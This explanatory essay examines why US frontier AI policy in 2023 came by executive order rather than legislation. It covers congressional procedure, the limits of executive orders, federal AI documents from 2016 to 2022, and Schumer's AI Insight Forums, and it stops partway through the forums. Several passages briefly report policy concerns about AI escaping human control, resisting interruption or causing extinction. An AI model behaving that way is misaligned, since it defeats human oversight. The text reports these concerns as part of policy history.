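# Why the United States made its 2023 frontier AI policy by executive order and not by law

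## The two explanations, and how Congress and the president make policy

The United States had no federal rules for the most capable artificial intelligence models until 30 October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order instructed federal agencies to require companies training the largest models to report to the government on their work and on the dangerous capabilities that their tests revealed. That year Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who led the Senate majority, held nine closed meetings with experts and executives, called the AI Insight Forums. Members of Congress also introduced many AI bills, but Congress passed no law governing the most powerful models. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, on the day he returned to office.

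By late 2023 the most serious worries about AI had reached the top of the government. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), Schumer introduced the eighth Senate AI forum as a discussion of long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios". People in the room told Axios (*What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*, 2023) that he asked each guest for a "p(doom)", the probability that highly general AI would prove disastrous for humanity, though Schumer confirmed only that the topic came up. Yet no federal policy had addressed risks of this kind before 2023, and no statute followed. Why was there no policy earlier, and why did it come as an order that the next president could cancel?

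### Frontier AI, catastrophic risk and compute thresholds

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and those about to surpass them. A general-purpose model can write, program and answer questions across many fields, whereas a narrow system does one job, such as reading X-rays. Because the most capable models keep changing, a law cannot usefully list the models it covers and has to describe them by some property that future models will share.

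Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. One possible cause is misuse. Schumer, for example, asked the eighth forum whether AI could make it easier to create a deadly new pathogen. Another is loss of human control over a system that has become more capable than the people running it. Biased hiring software, faked videos and lost jobs fall outside the term, however serious they are, so a government can have many AI policies without having any on catastrophic risk.

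A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. It is counted in operations, which are single additions or multiplications. Executive Order 14110 set its main threshold at 10^26 operations. Rule-makers like the measure because developers can estimate it before training starts, and because models trained with more computation have generally been more capable. But it is only a proxy for danger, since the threshold can cover harmless models and could miss a dangerous one trained with a more efficient method.

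### Gridlock and disbelief

One explanation for the lack of a law is legislative gridlock, in which Congress fails to enact a measure that members have proposed and that has substantial support, because of obstacles in its procedure and the division between the parties. On this account, enough people in office wanted a law, but procedure and party division kept Congress from passing one. A bill that fails because few members support it is not a case of gridlock.

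The other explanation is official disbelief, meaning that office-holders thought catastrophic AI risk was unreal, or too remote to need policy now. On this account, the process for making policy hardly matters, because office-holders saw no reason to use it.

Inattention and belief without urgency both look much like disbelief from the outside. An inattentive official has never considered the matter. A senator who has never heard the argument that AI could help someone build a biological weapon might accept it after an afternoon's briefing, while one who has dismissed it as science fiction needs a different kind of persuading. An official who believes without urgency accepts that the risk is real and that it calls for policy, but spends the year on the budget, the border or a war. Someone who thinks the danger is too far off to need policy now counts as a disbeliever, but someone who thinks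 the government should act and never gets round to it does not.

Any of these can end with Congress passing no law. They leave different evidence, such as stalled bills, recorded dismissals or silence, which can distinguish them. Both explanations can also be true, but of different years or of different people in the same year.

### How a bill becomes law, and where it can stop

The gridlock explanation depends on how Congress passes bills. Congress has two chambers, the House of Representatives with 435 voting members and the Senate with 100. Both must pass a bill in identical form before the end of the two-year Congress in which a member introduced it. A bill left unfinished must be reintroduced in a new Congress and start over. The Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, describes the usual stages in *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress*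 (2025) and notes that many bills do not follow them in order.

Any member may introduce a bill, which the chamber then refers to the committee that handles its subject. The House may split a bill among several committees, while the Senate almost always picks the one committee whose subject predominates. Committees receive far more bills than they can pursue, and the chair, who always belongs to the majority party, decides which ones get attention. The chair may call a hearing, at which agencies, companies and other interested groups testify, but a bill can advance without one. The decisive step is the markup, a meeting at which committee members vote on amendments and then decide, by majority, whether to report the bill to the full chamber. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect the bill to win that vote. Many bills therefore stop in committee without anyone having voted against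 them, and this would happen even in a Congress that worked well. A bill that dies there may have failed because of gridlock, because of disbelief, or because the chair had too many other bills to consider.

A bill reported by a committee goes on a calendar, a list of bills that the chamber could take up. In the House, the majority party's leaders choose bills from it. They pass most bills under "suspension of the rules", which allows forty minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires a two-thirds vote. For more contested bills they use the Rules Committee, where the majority holds nine seats to the minority's four. The committee drafts terms of debate for each bill, and the House adopts those terms and passes the bill by simple majority, so a united majority can pass nearly anything.

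In the Senate, a simple majority cannot end debate on most questions, so opponents can filibuster, which means prolonging debate (or threatening to) until the majority gives up. The Senate can end a filibuster through a procedure called cloture. Sixteen senators sign a motion, and the Senate votes on it two session days later. If three-fifths of the whole Senate agree, usually 60 senators, at most 30 more hours of consideration remain before a final vote. The final vote needs only a simple majority, but a filibustered bill usually needs 60 votes to get that far. The motion to take up the bill is normally open to debate as well, so opponents can make the majority go through cloture twice. Determined opponents can therefore use up days of the Senate's limited floor time even on a bill with 70 firm supporters.

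Senators usually avoid all this by unanimous consent. The leader asks that the Senate take up a bill, perhaps on agreed terms, and it does so unless a senator objects. When a senator tells the leader in advance that he or she would object, and the leader drops the request, the senator has placed a "hold" on the bill. The leader can still try for 60 votes, but a hold often kills a minor bill that nobody will spend a week of floor time on.

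After one chamber passes a bill, the other must act on it, and often accepts the text unchanged. Otherwise the chambers trade amended versions or appoint a conference committee, with members from both, to negotiate a single text that each chamber must then approve without changes. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, but attempts seldom succeed.

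The 118th Congress, which sat from January 2023 to January 2025, had to legislate with power split between the parties. The House opened with 222 Republicans, 212 Democrats and one vacant seat, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 118th Congress* (2024), and the Senate with 49 Republicans, 48 Democrats and three independents who sided with the Democrats. If every member voted and all Democrats opposed a bill, House Republicans could lose four of their own members and still pass it. Senate Democrats and their allies had 51 votes, nine short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster. Any AI law therefore needed a Republican House leadership willing to schedule it, the support of at least nine Republican senators (or no objection from any senator) and the signature of a Democratic president.

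The 118th Congress passed few laws by most counts. The National Archives' *118th Congress* lists 274 laws, 240 of them from the second year. Members had introduced nearly 19,000 bills, according to the Washington Examiner's *Current Congress on track to end as least productive in the modern era*. That is about one law for every seventy bills, though a proposal's chance of passing was somewhat better because members often introduce the same one in both chambers. In the last days of 2024, with some laws still awaiting signature, Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024) put the total at the lowest since at least the 1980s. The article attributed the low total to brinkmanship between the Republican House and the Democratic Senate and White House at every budget deadline, and to quarrels among House Republicans, who had removed their own Speaker, Kevin McCarthy.

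The decline in these counts began decades ago. Roll Call's *Lawmaking lows?* (2024) reported that Congresses of the 1950s averaged around 828 laws each, and output has trended downward since. A writer for The Conversation objected that complaints about an unproductive Congress often mislead because they lack context. The Archives' list supports this point, since a two-page change to Social Security and a 240-page water resources act each count as one law. The total also cannot explain why any particular bill passed or failed.

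A raw count also misses measures passed as part of other laws. Some bills are "must-pass", meaning that letting them fail would be so disruptive or embarrassing that leaders of both parties find time for them. The best example is the annual defense authorization, which sets policy for the military and authorizes its funding but does not supply it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), Congress had enacted one for 64 consecutive fiscal years through 2025. Partly because it passes so reliably, members often add measures that belong to other committees. The 2025 act contained 794 pages of provisions.

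A small bill attached to the annual defense bill needs no floor time of its own, and a senator who would have placed a hold on it must decide whether the objection is worth delaying the whole defense bill. But the sponsor needs the consent of the people who write the defense bill, and usually of the committee with jurisdiction over the measure. Negotiators from the two chambers can still drop a provision at the end, even one that a chamber has already passed, and their joint explanation of the final text includes a section on the provisions they dropped. In December 2023, shortly before that year's defense text appeared, Axios expected it to include some AI provisions, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who helped lead the forums, said Congress would have to treat AI as part of the bill's focus every year.

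Gridlock and disbelief are hard to separate as explanations because one person can stop a bill at many points in Congress. A committee chair who thinks the danger is fantasy can leave a bill unscheduled, and a single senator who agrees can block unanimous consent. Both explanations apply in such cases, because disbelief is the person's reason for using the procedure that stops the bill. Counting stalled bills is therefore not enough to separate the two explanations, which requires knowing who stopped each bill and why.

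### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order requires none of these votes. Customarily, the White House budget office circulates a draft among the affected agencies, and Justice Department lawyers then check its legality. The president signs the order, and it takes effect. *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021) notes that presidents have sometimes skipped these reviews without legal penalty.

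An executive order is faster than a law, but it can use only powers the president already has, either from the Constitution or from a statute in which Congress has delegated them. Presidents can easily direct their own agencies, and they have used orders to set up advisory committees and tell departments to review how they serve the public. Imposing duties on private companies is harder. In 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to keep a strike from halting production. The Supreme Court struck the order down because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorized it. Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in that case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, set out what became the standard test. The president's authority is greatest when Congress has granted the power, uncertain when Congress has been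 silent, and weakest when he acts against the will of Congress.

Congress had passed no law on frontier models for Biden to carry out, so an order that bound AI developers had to rely on an older statute. His lawyers chose the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct industry, and collect information from it, for national defense. Richards uses the same act to show how delegation works. It allows the president to give defense-related contracts priority and to allocate materials, and Trump invoked it in April 2020 to keep meat and poultry plants running during the pandemic. Biden's order used the act for a milder purpose, requiring reports from companies. A court reviewing an order of this kind would start with the words of the statute and ask whether they authorize the order. Opponents can also sue over the steps an agency takes to carry it out.

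Money is a firmer limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* explains that the Constitution gives the president no power to spend, and that federal agencies may not commit more than Congress has provided or use funds for purposes other than those it named. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled against a Trump order that withheld grants from cities that declined to help with immigration enforcement, because Congress had not let the president add that condition. A president can tell a department to open a new AI office, but the department will have to pay the staff from its existing budget until Congress votes for more money.

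An order also cannot bind the next president. It stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, but a successor can revoke it with another order, for any reason and without anyone's approval. Richards traces a rule that required federal contractors to post notices telling workers that they need not join a union. George H. W. Bush imposed the rule in 1992, Bill Clinton revoked it in 1993, George W. Bush brought it back in 2001 and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009. Congress can also undo an order if it rests on power that Congress delegated, or write the order's contents into a statute so that a later president cannot revoke them by order. Either step takes a bill, which has to get past a committee chair, 60 senators and the House.

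## What federal policy said about catastrophic AI risk before 2023

In October 2016, seven years before Biden signed his order, a White House report described a future in which humans lose control of AI and machines might drive humanity extinct. It advised that this prospect should have little effect on policy for the time being. Most federal AI documents of the next six years did not mention the subject, and the few that did usually did so in a sentence or two.

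### The Obama White House, 2016

In May 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on science, announced a series of workshops on AI, including one in June on safety and control. The office also asked for written comments and received 161. A new subcommittee, with members from the White House and twenty departments and agencies, used this material to write the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

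The council distinguished narrow AI from general AI, a hypothetical system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. It agreed with what it took to be the consensus among private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. In a cover letter, John Holdren, Obama's science adviser, and Megan Smith, his chief technology officer, wrote that general AI was very unlikely within twenty years.

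The passage on catastrophic risk describes an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems repeatedly design better successors until machines far exceed human intelligence. In the worst version, people can neither understand nor control machines that run many critical systems, which leaves humans "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". The council noted that science fiction had long used this scenario and that some industry leaders had recently voiced the same fear. In a footnote, it doubted that such explosive growth was likely, or even possible.

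The council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". It reasoned that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near and medium term whether or not the fears were justified. The best way to prepare for speculative dangers, it argued, was to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused, and to fund research on the more distant ones. Harmful superintelligence deserved some attention, it said, but should not be the main driver of policy.

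This argument is plainly right for some policies, since protecting computers from hackers is worth doing whether or not the larger danger is real. It is less convincing for measures that make little sense unless that danger is real, such as requiring a developer to test whether its model can evade human control. In 2016 no company had a model worth testing in that way, so postponing such measures did little harm, but the argument depended on somebody noticing when that changed.

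The council did recommend monitoring AI progress. It cited a survey of AI researchers in which half thought human-level AI at least 50 percent likely by 2040, then 24 years away. But it warned that such forecasts had a poor record, and one large review had found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. Milestones seemed a better guide than dates, and the researchers officials consulted proposed several. One was a system that could handle a much wider range of loosely structured tasks, for example a robot that did all the routine housework a person can. Another was a single method that replaced the separate ones then used for different tasks. The most commonly cited was transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to another. The council's example was a model that learned to translate English into Spanish and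 used that knowledge to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian.

By the end of 2022, anyone with a web browser could use a chatbot that did all of those language tasks, but no robot could do the housework. On a generous reading, AI had reached two of the three milestones within about six years.

The council made three recommendations about this monitoring. Its own subcommittee should report regularly to senior officials on milestones, the government should watch for milestones in other countries, and companies should keep the government informed of their progress, including the likelihood that they would reach a milestone soon. The last recommendation resembles the reporting that Biden's 2023 order required, but in 2016 it was voluntary. The council also recognized that competition could make commercial labs more secretive and their progress harder to follow.

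The council based its approach to regulation on products. The agencies that already regulated cars and aircraft, for example, would also regulate the AI in them. Before writing new rules, officials were to ask whether existing ones covered the added risk. They were also to consider whether rules would raise costs or slow useful inventions. A general-purpose model that is not part of a regulated product has no obvious place in this scheme.

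Federal research planners went into more technical detail. NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, issued alongside the council's report by the program that coordinates federal computing research, contains a short section on long-term safety and "value-alignment", the problem of making a system's goals match those of its users. The planners accepted that AI systems might eventually become capable of "recursive self-improvement", rewriting their own software without human programmers. They called for research on several safeguards:

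- systems that monitor themselves for departures from their designers' goals
- ways to confine a system while people evaluate it
- methods by which a system could infer what its users want
- value frameworks that provably resist a system's changes to itself

In the same month, one White House document called for research on confining self-modifying machines and cited a survey of responses to catastrophic risk from general AI, while another advised against letting concerns about such machines shape policy. The two positions are compatible, since the second document also recommended research, but research funding places no duty on anyone who builds AI.

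*White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligent AI, reprinted some of the written comments that officials received. Tim Day of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce thought that fears of rogue AI rested on the mistaken idea that machines could acquire a will of their own. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society in the United States, told the White House that most AI researchers were skeptical about superintelligence. It also described research on AI safety as urgent and suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in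 some settings so that people could keep control.

Others took the long-term problem seriously. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had done much to popularize the worry, proposed research topics that included keeping a system from resisting human interruption. Ian Goodfellow, then a researcher at OpenAI, suggested public funding so that alignment research could start early. MIRI called the resulting report "very promising", mainly because the council had acknowledged the debate and recommended research on longer-term capabilities. In 2016, even the people most worried about superintelligence were not complaining that the White House had refused to regulate.

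Obama made similar points in an interview with *Wired* that month. According to MIRI's account, he thought general AI was still a reasonably long way off and had told his national security team to worry more about near-term security. He added that "there's some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general intelligence approaching. If it arrived over three decades or five, he said, later generations would see it coming and work out what to do. A World Economic Forum article (2016) quoted him as saying that "most people aren't spending a lot of time right now worrying about singularity" and that they were worrying instead about whether a machine would take their job.

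The Obama administration's follow-up report, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, was also about jobs. Staff from several White House offices, including the president's economic advisers, published it in December 2016, a month before Obama left office.

### Leadership and "narrow" AI under Trump

Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (February 2019), was Donald Trump's main AI policy in his first term. It does not mention catastrophic risk, superintelligence or loss of control. It directed agencies to prioritize AI research in their budgets, open more federal data and computing power to researchers, help train workers and reduce barriers to the use of AI. It also sought to protect the country's advantage in AI from "strategic competitors and foreign adversaries". It treats safety mostly as something to preserve while officials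 remove obstacles, such as barriers to "safe testing and deployment".

The order also required an action plan for protecting that advantage, and allowed the government to classify all or part of the plan. The public text therefore cannot show whether security officials discussed more serious dangers in private, though nothing in the order suggests that they did.

The order gave the White House budget office 180 days to issue guidance on regulating AI, but the office did not issue the final memorandum until November 2020. The memorandum is the clearest case in these years of officials deliberately setting general AI aside. It covered only narrow AI and excluded general AI, including systems that might improve their own abilities beyond the human level, as more theoretical. For narrow AI, the budget office told agencies to avoid precautionary rules so strict that the public would lose the technology's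 benefits. The memorandum did not claim that general AI would be harmless, or say who should consider its risks.

*The National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan* (2019), an update of the 2016 plan, still listed long-term safety and value alignment among the areas that needed more investment, and still cited the survey on catastrophic risk. The new material called for methods to make the "containment" of AI safe, and for those methods to keep pace with the capability of the systems. But it described recent progress in terms of more immediate failures, such as inputs crafted to fool a system or attackers corrupting its training data. The new agency programs listed under safety and security dealt mainly with such attacks and with automated vehicles.

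In March 2017 Steven Mnuchin, Trump's treasury secretary, told Axios that AI displacing workers was not on his department's radar and might be 50 to 100 years away. He was not speaking about catastrophic risk, but an official who thought job losses from AI might be that distant was unlikely to be planning for superintelligence.

### What Congress enacted on AI

Congress legislated on AI in these years, mostly through the annual defense authorization act. The act passed in 2018 established the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise on the technology's military and economic consequences. The act passed at the end of 2020 included the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, the most substantial AI law Congress had enacted up to then.

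Trump vetoed that defense bill on 23 December 2020 for reasons unrelated to AI. He wanted Congress to repeal a law shielding internet companies from liability for what their users post, and he objected to renaming military bases that honored Confederate officers. The House voted to override him on 28 December and the Senate on 1 January 2021, which put the AI act into law along with the rest of the bill.

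The act deals with organization and research. As codified in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, it set up a White House office to coordinate federal AI work, an interagency committee, an outside advisory committee and a task force on giving researchers access to computing power. It also provided for a network of research institutes and for AI programs at several agencies, including an AI center at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and a health initiative for veterans. It did not limit the models private companies could train or require companies to report on them. Two parts of the act mattered later. Executive Order 14110 adopted its definition of artificial intelligence, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. The act also instructed the National Institute of Standards and Technology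 (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

Congress also passed smaller AI measures outside the defense bill. The AI in Government Act, part of a December 2020 spending law, created a center to help agencies adopt AI. A separate law that month supported research on detecting faked images and video. In October 2022 Biden signed the AI Training Act, which required training on AI and its risks for federal employees who buy technology. It passed as a separate bill, so a modest AI measure with support in both parties did not always have to be attached to the defense bill. None of these laws regulated the development of advanced AI.

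### The security commission and the Biden administration

The commission that Congress created in 2018 came closer to addressing catastrophic AI risk than any law did. Chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, it published a final report of more than 700 pages in March 2021, mostly about competition with China. The commissioners warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era, and they proposed doubling federal spending on non-defense AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026.

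In their discussion of biology, the commissioners warned that AI might help an adversary make a pathogen more lethal or target it at people with a particular genetic profile. They advised the government to affirm publicly that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. They wrote only briefly about general AI, saying that more general capabilities could arrive in leaps and bring new risks, so the country should monitor progress and invest in keeping AI systems aligned with human goals and values. This resembled the council's 2016 advice, except that the commissioners did not say such concerns should have little effect on policy. They also did not propose that AI developers obtain a license or report dangerous capabilities.

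One of the commissioners, Jason Matheny, is the clearest example of an official who took the risk of human extinction seriously well before it was a common subject in Washington. In 2007 he published a paper in the journal *Risk Analysis* on reducing that risk in general. He later directed the intelligence agencies' advanced research office. In 2021, two years before the order, he took a senior post in the Biden White House, working on technology and national security.

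In October 2022 the Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, the administration's best-known AI document of that year. It set out principles, with no legal force, for automated systems that affect people's rights, opportunities and access to essential services, such as software that screens job applicants or sets bail. The principles called for safe and effective systems, privacy, protection from discrimination, an explanation of how a system reached its decision and the option of dealing with a human instead. Safety here meant testing a system before use and monitoring it afterward for harm to the people it affects. The Blueprint did not cover mass-casualty weapons or the loss of control over advanced AI.

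That same month, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to China of the advanced chips used to train large AI models, partly on the grounds that China could use them to develop weapons of mass destruction. The Pentagon's review of nuclear policy, also released that month, committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for the actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither measure placed new obligations on American companies training large models in the United States.

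NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI, on 26 January 2023. Most of it describes how to assign responsibility for risks, identify them, measure them and decide what to do about them. In one sentence, NIST advised that if a system presents unacceptable risks, including where "catastrophic risks are present", its development and deployment should stop safely until people can manage the risks sufficiently. NIST also listed, among practical approaches to safety, the ability to shut down or change a system that departs from its intended behavior.

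Taken literally, NIST's advice is stronger than anything in the 2016 report, because it calls for halting development. But NIST gave no test for when a risk is catastrophic, and left that judgment to the organization that would have to stop its own project.

### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

The law that came nearest to addressing catastrophic AI risk before 2023 covered global catastrophic risks in general, not AI specifically. Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced it as the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in June 2022. They were their parties' senior members on the Senate homeland security committee, which Peters chaired, so the people who could most easily have stopped the bill in committee already supported it. Congress included a version in the defense authorization act that Biden signed on 23 December 2022.

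The act covers events severe enough to set back human civilization across the world, and threats that could end in human extinction. Its examples include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change, and intentional or accidental threats from the development and use of emerging technologies. The definition does not name artificial intelligence, but its reference to emerging technologies is broad enough to include it, and the officials responsible for the law read it that way. In 2024 RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the government, published the assessment the act required, which included AI as one of six hazards.

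The enacted law requires the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of these risks, report to Congress and repeat both every ten years. They must also plan how the country would meet people's basic needs after such a disaster. These are disaster-planning duties for federal agencies, which could fulfill them without questioning any AI company.

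Still, Congress had voted, with support from leaders of both parties, to treat human extinction as a proper subject for federal planning. The vote shows that Portman, Peters and the defense bill's negotiators did not dismiss the whole subject as fantasy. It is poor evidence of what most members thought about AI, because they were voting on the entire bill, which was thousands of pages long.

### Bills and voices in Congress

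No bill introduced before 2023 is known to have proposed regulating advanced AI because of catastrophic risk. The better-known proposals had other aims. The FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017, from Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and colleagues in both parties and both chambers, defined artificial general intelligence in words close to those of the 2016 White House report, but it would only have created an advisory committee. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, which Democrats introduced in 2019 and again in 2022, would have required large companies to assess automated decision systems for bias and other harms to consumers.

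This negative finding deserves moderate confidence. Members introduce thousands of bills in each Congress, and a provision on advanced AI could be buried in a long defense or research bill, or could use terms such as "autonomous systems" that a search for "artificial intelligence" would miss. Drafts that members circulated but never introduced leave little public trace. A prominent bill, or one that reached a committee vote, would be much harder to overlook, because advocates and historians of AI policy have had good reason to look for a precedent. It is therefore very likely that no such proposal advanced, although someone may have written one.

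Congress had opportunities to hear the argument about catastrophic risk. In November 2016 Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired a Senate subcommittee hearing titled "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". One witness was Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, which had been established the year before to develop general AI safely. In 2018 the leaders of a House subcommittee on information technology, the Republican Will Hurd and the Democrat Robin Kelly, published a paper on AI after a series of hearings. The paper concentrated on jobs, privacy, bias and malicious use. Malicious use overlaps with catastrophic misuse, but the paper did not lead to rules for developers.

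Portman had the longest record of interest of any member. He and Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, and in 2021 they urged the National Science Foundation to give more weight to safety and ethics in the AI research it funds. Portman retired from the Senate on 3 January 2023, shortly after his catastrophic risk act became law and before Congress took up frontier AI. Heinrich stayed and later helped Schumer run the forums.

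In the House, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a degree in computer science, published an essay in the *New York Times* in January 2023 saying that unregulated AI alarmed him. He asked readers to imagine autonomous weapons roaming the streets, hackers using AI for devastating cyberattacks, and AI making biased decisions about people's lives. He thought members of Congress lacked the expertise to regulate AI well by passing a law for each use, so he proposed a dedicated federal agency, with a commission to study its design first. A few days later he introduced a short resolution, written by ChatGPT at his request, urging the House to examine AI.

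## How Schumer's AI Insight Forums worked and what they produced

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within a few months the daily news was covering catastrophic AI risk. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories included Elon Musk, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who had shared the Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, for research behind modern AI. No major lab stopped, but nearly 34,000 people had signed by December, according to *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023), a running record of the Senate's meetings for the news site Tech Policy Press.

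On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most capable models. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, read out Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, was more explicit in a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, two of OpenAI's main rivals. After that, any senator who followed AI had probably heard the argument that it could cause human extinction.

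### The SAFE framework and the case against ordinary hearings

Schumer had announced a push for AI legislation in April, as CIO Dive noted, and on 21 June he explained it in a speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In the transcript that CSIS (2023) published, he described months of talks with more than 100 developers, executives, scientists and advocates, and presented the result as the SAFE Innovation Framework. Innovation was to be the "North Star", and the four letters stood for the conditions he attached to it:

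- Security: stopping hostile governments and criminal groups from misusing American AI, and protecting workers whose jobs it threatens
- Accountability: rules for companies that might use AI to track children, exploit people with addictions, discriminate in hiring or take artists' work without paying
- Foundations: protecting democracy, above all elections
- Explainability: requiring companies to tell users, in simple terms, why a system gave a particular answer

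Schumer gave loss of control no heading of its own. He mentioned it at the end of a list of dangers, after lost jobs, misinformation and new weapons, as "the risk of being unable to manage this technology altogether". But he included "guarding against doomsday scenarios" among the subjects he wanted experts to discuss, so the topic was on the Senate's program almost three months before the first meeting.

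Schumer wanted to hold these discussions in AI Insight Forums because he thought ordinary hearings could not teach Congress enough in time. In a hearing, each senator questions the witnesses for about five minutes, often on a different point from the senator before. He said Congress had long experience with labor, health care and defense, but with AI even the experts were unsure which questions policymakers should ask. If members followed the usual process, he thought, AI would have changed by the time they acted. He hoped to bring people who disagreed together around one table and do "years of work in a matter of months".

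Schumer said he would rely on committee chairs to develop the proposals. The forums could not advance a bill, so they could help only if senators were holding back because they knew too little or had not yet found common ground.

Schumer promised to work hard for "comprehensive legislation" but warned that success was not guaranteed. When asked for a timeline, he said it would take months, not years.

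### Four hosts and a closed room

Schumer ran the forums with Martin Heinrich, a fellow Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young of Indiana. They called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. In a report the following May, they also explained that they had worked outside the committees because AI did not fit neatly into any one committee's jurisdiction. They invited all their colleagues and relevant Senate staff to the forums, which were closed to the press and public. The hosts moderated, and the experts did most of the talking.

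The table gives the date and subject of each forum, with the number of participants that Miller listed.

| Forum | Date (2023) | Subject | Participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 13 September | Opening discussion | 22 |
| 2 | 24 October | Innovation | 21 |
| 3 | 1 November | Workforce | 15 |
| 4 | 1 November | High-impact uses, such as finance and health care | 16 |
| 5 | 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 |
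| 6 | 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 |
| 7 | 29 November | Transparency, explainability and copyright | 19 |
| 8 | 6 December | Risk, alignment and doomsday scenarios | 17 |
| 9 | 6 December | National security | 21 |

Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who attended the first forum, said that closed sessions for tech giants set a "terrible precedent" for developing legislation, and asked why even the press had been excluded. Some journalists called the event "scripted political theater". Senators could not ask questions at the forum, and roughly 60 percent of the speakers came from prominent tech companies. Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University computer scientist who spoke at the fourth forum, was unhappy with the balance of the first but thought later guest lists were better.

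Schumer defended the format for its candor. He told reporters outside the first forum that the participants had "talked to each other unvarnished" and that everyone had learned from everyone else, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*. The working group later wrote that it had wanted experts to challenge one another frankly and that the forums complemented committee hearings. Those hearings continued in public, and Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, held one on AI legislation the day before the first forum.

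Executives may well have spoken more freely without cameras, but the public knows about the discussions only from prepared texts and what participants chose to tell reporters afterward. The working group's report links to written statements from the eight later forums but none from the first, which most senators attended. If a senator had dismissed catastrophic risk there, the public might not have learned of it, so the forums are limited evidence of whether officials doubted that risk.

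### The first forum

The opening forum on 13 September brought together Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, union leaders, civil rights leaders and a few researchers. The working group's list has 31 names and Miller's has 22, probably because the working group's includes two people from each of nine organizations. More than 65 senators attended, about two-thirds of the chamber.

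Schumer asked the participants whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and he said every hand went up. He took this as an instruction to act. The question was easy to say yes to, since people who wanted a licensing agency, a labeling rule or a light national standard that would spare companies from fifty state laws could all agree. They disagreed about the method, with some wanting a new AI agency and others preferring to use existing bodies such as NIST.

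Schumer told reporters that the government would need guardrails against bias, job losses and "even some of the more doomsday scenarios that were presented". He argued that voluntary promises would not be enough because companies that ignored them would push the others to lower their standards. Another participant asked for $32 billion to support innovation, the annual amount that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had proposed in 2021.

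Several senators worried that the forums would lead nowhere. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, said she had expected "a nothingburger" but had learned a lot.

### Money, elections and copyright

The guests at the second forum included Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who the week before had published a manifesto against slowing down technology, and Max Tegmark, the president of the institute behind the pause letter. One participant told Miller that the tension over regulation was plain but did not seem insurmountable. Everyone present did agree, according to the working group, that federal spending on AI research should reach at least the level the commission had recommended.

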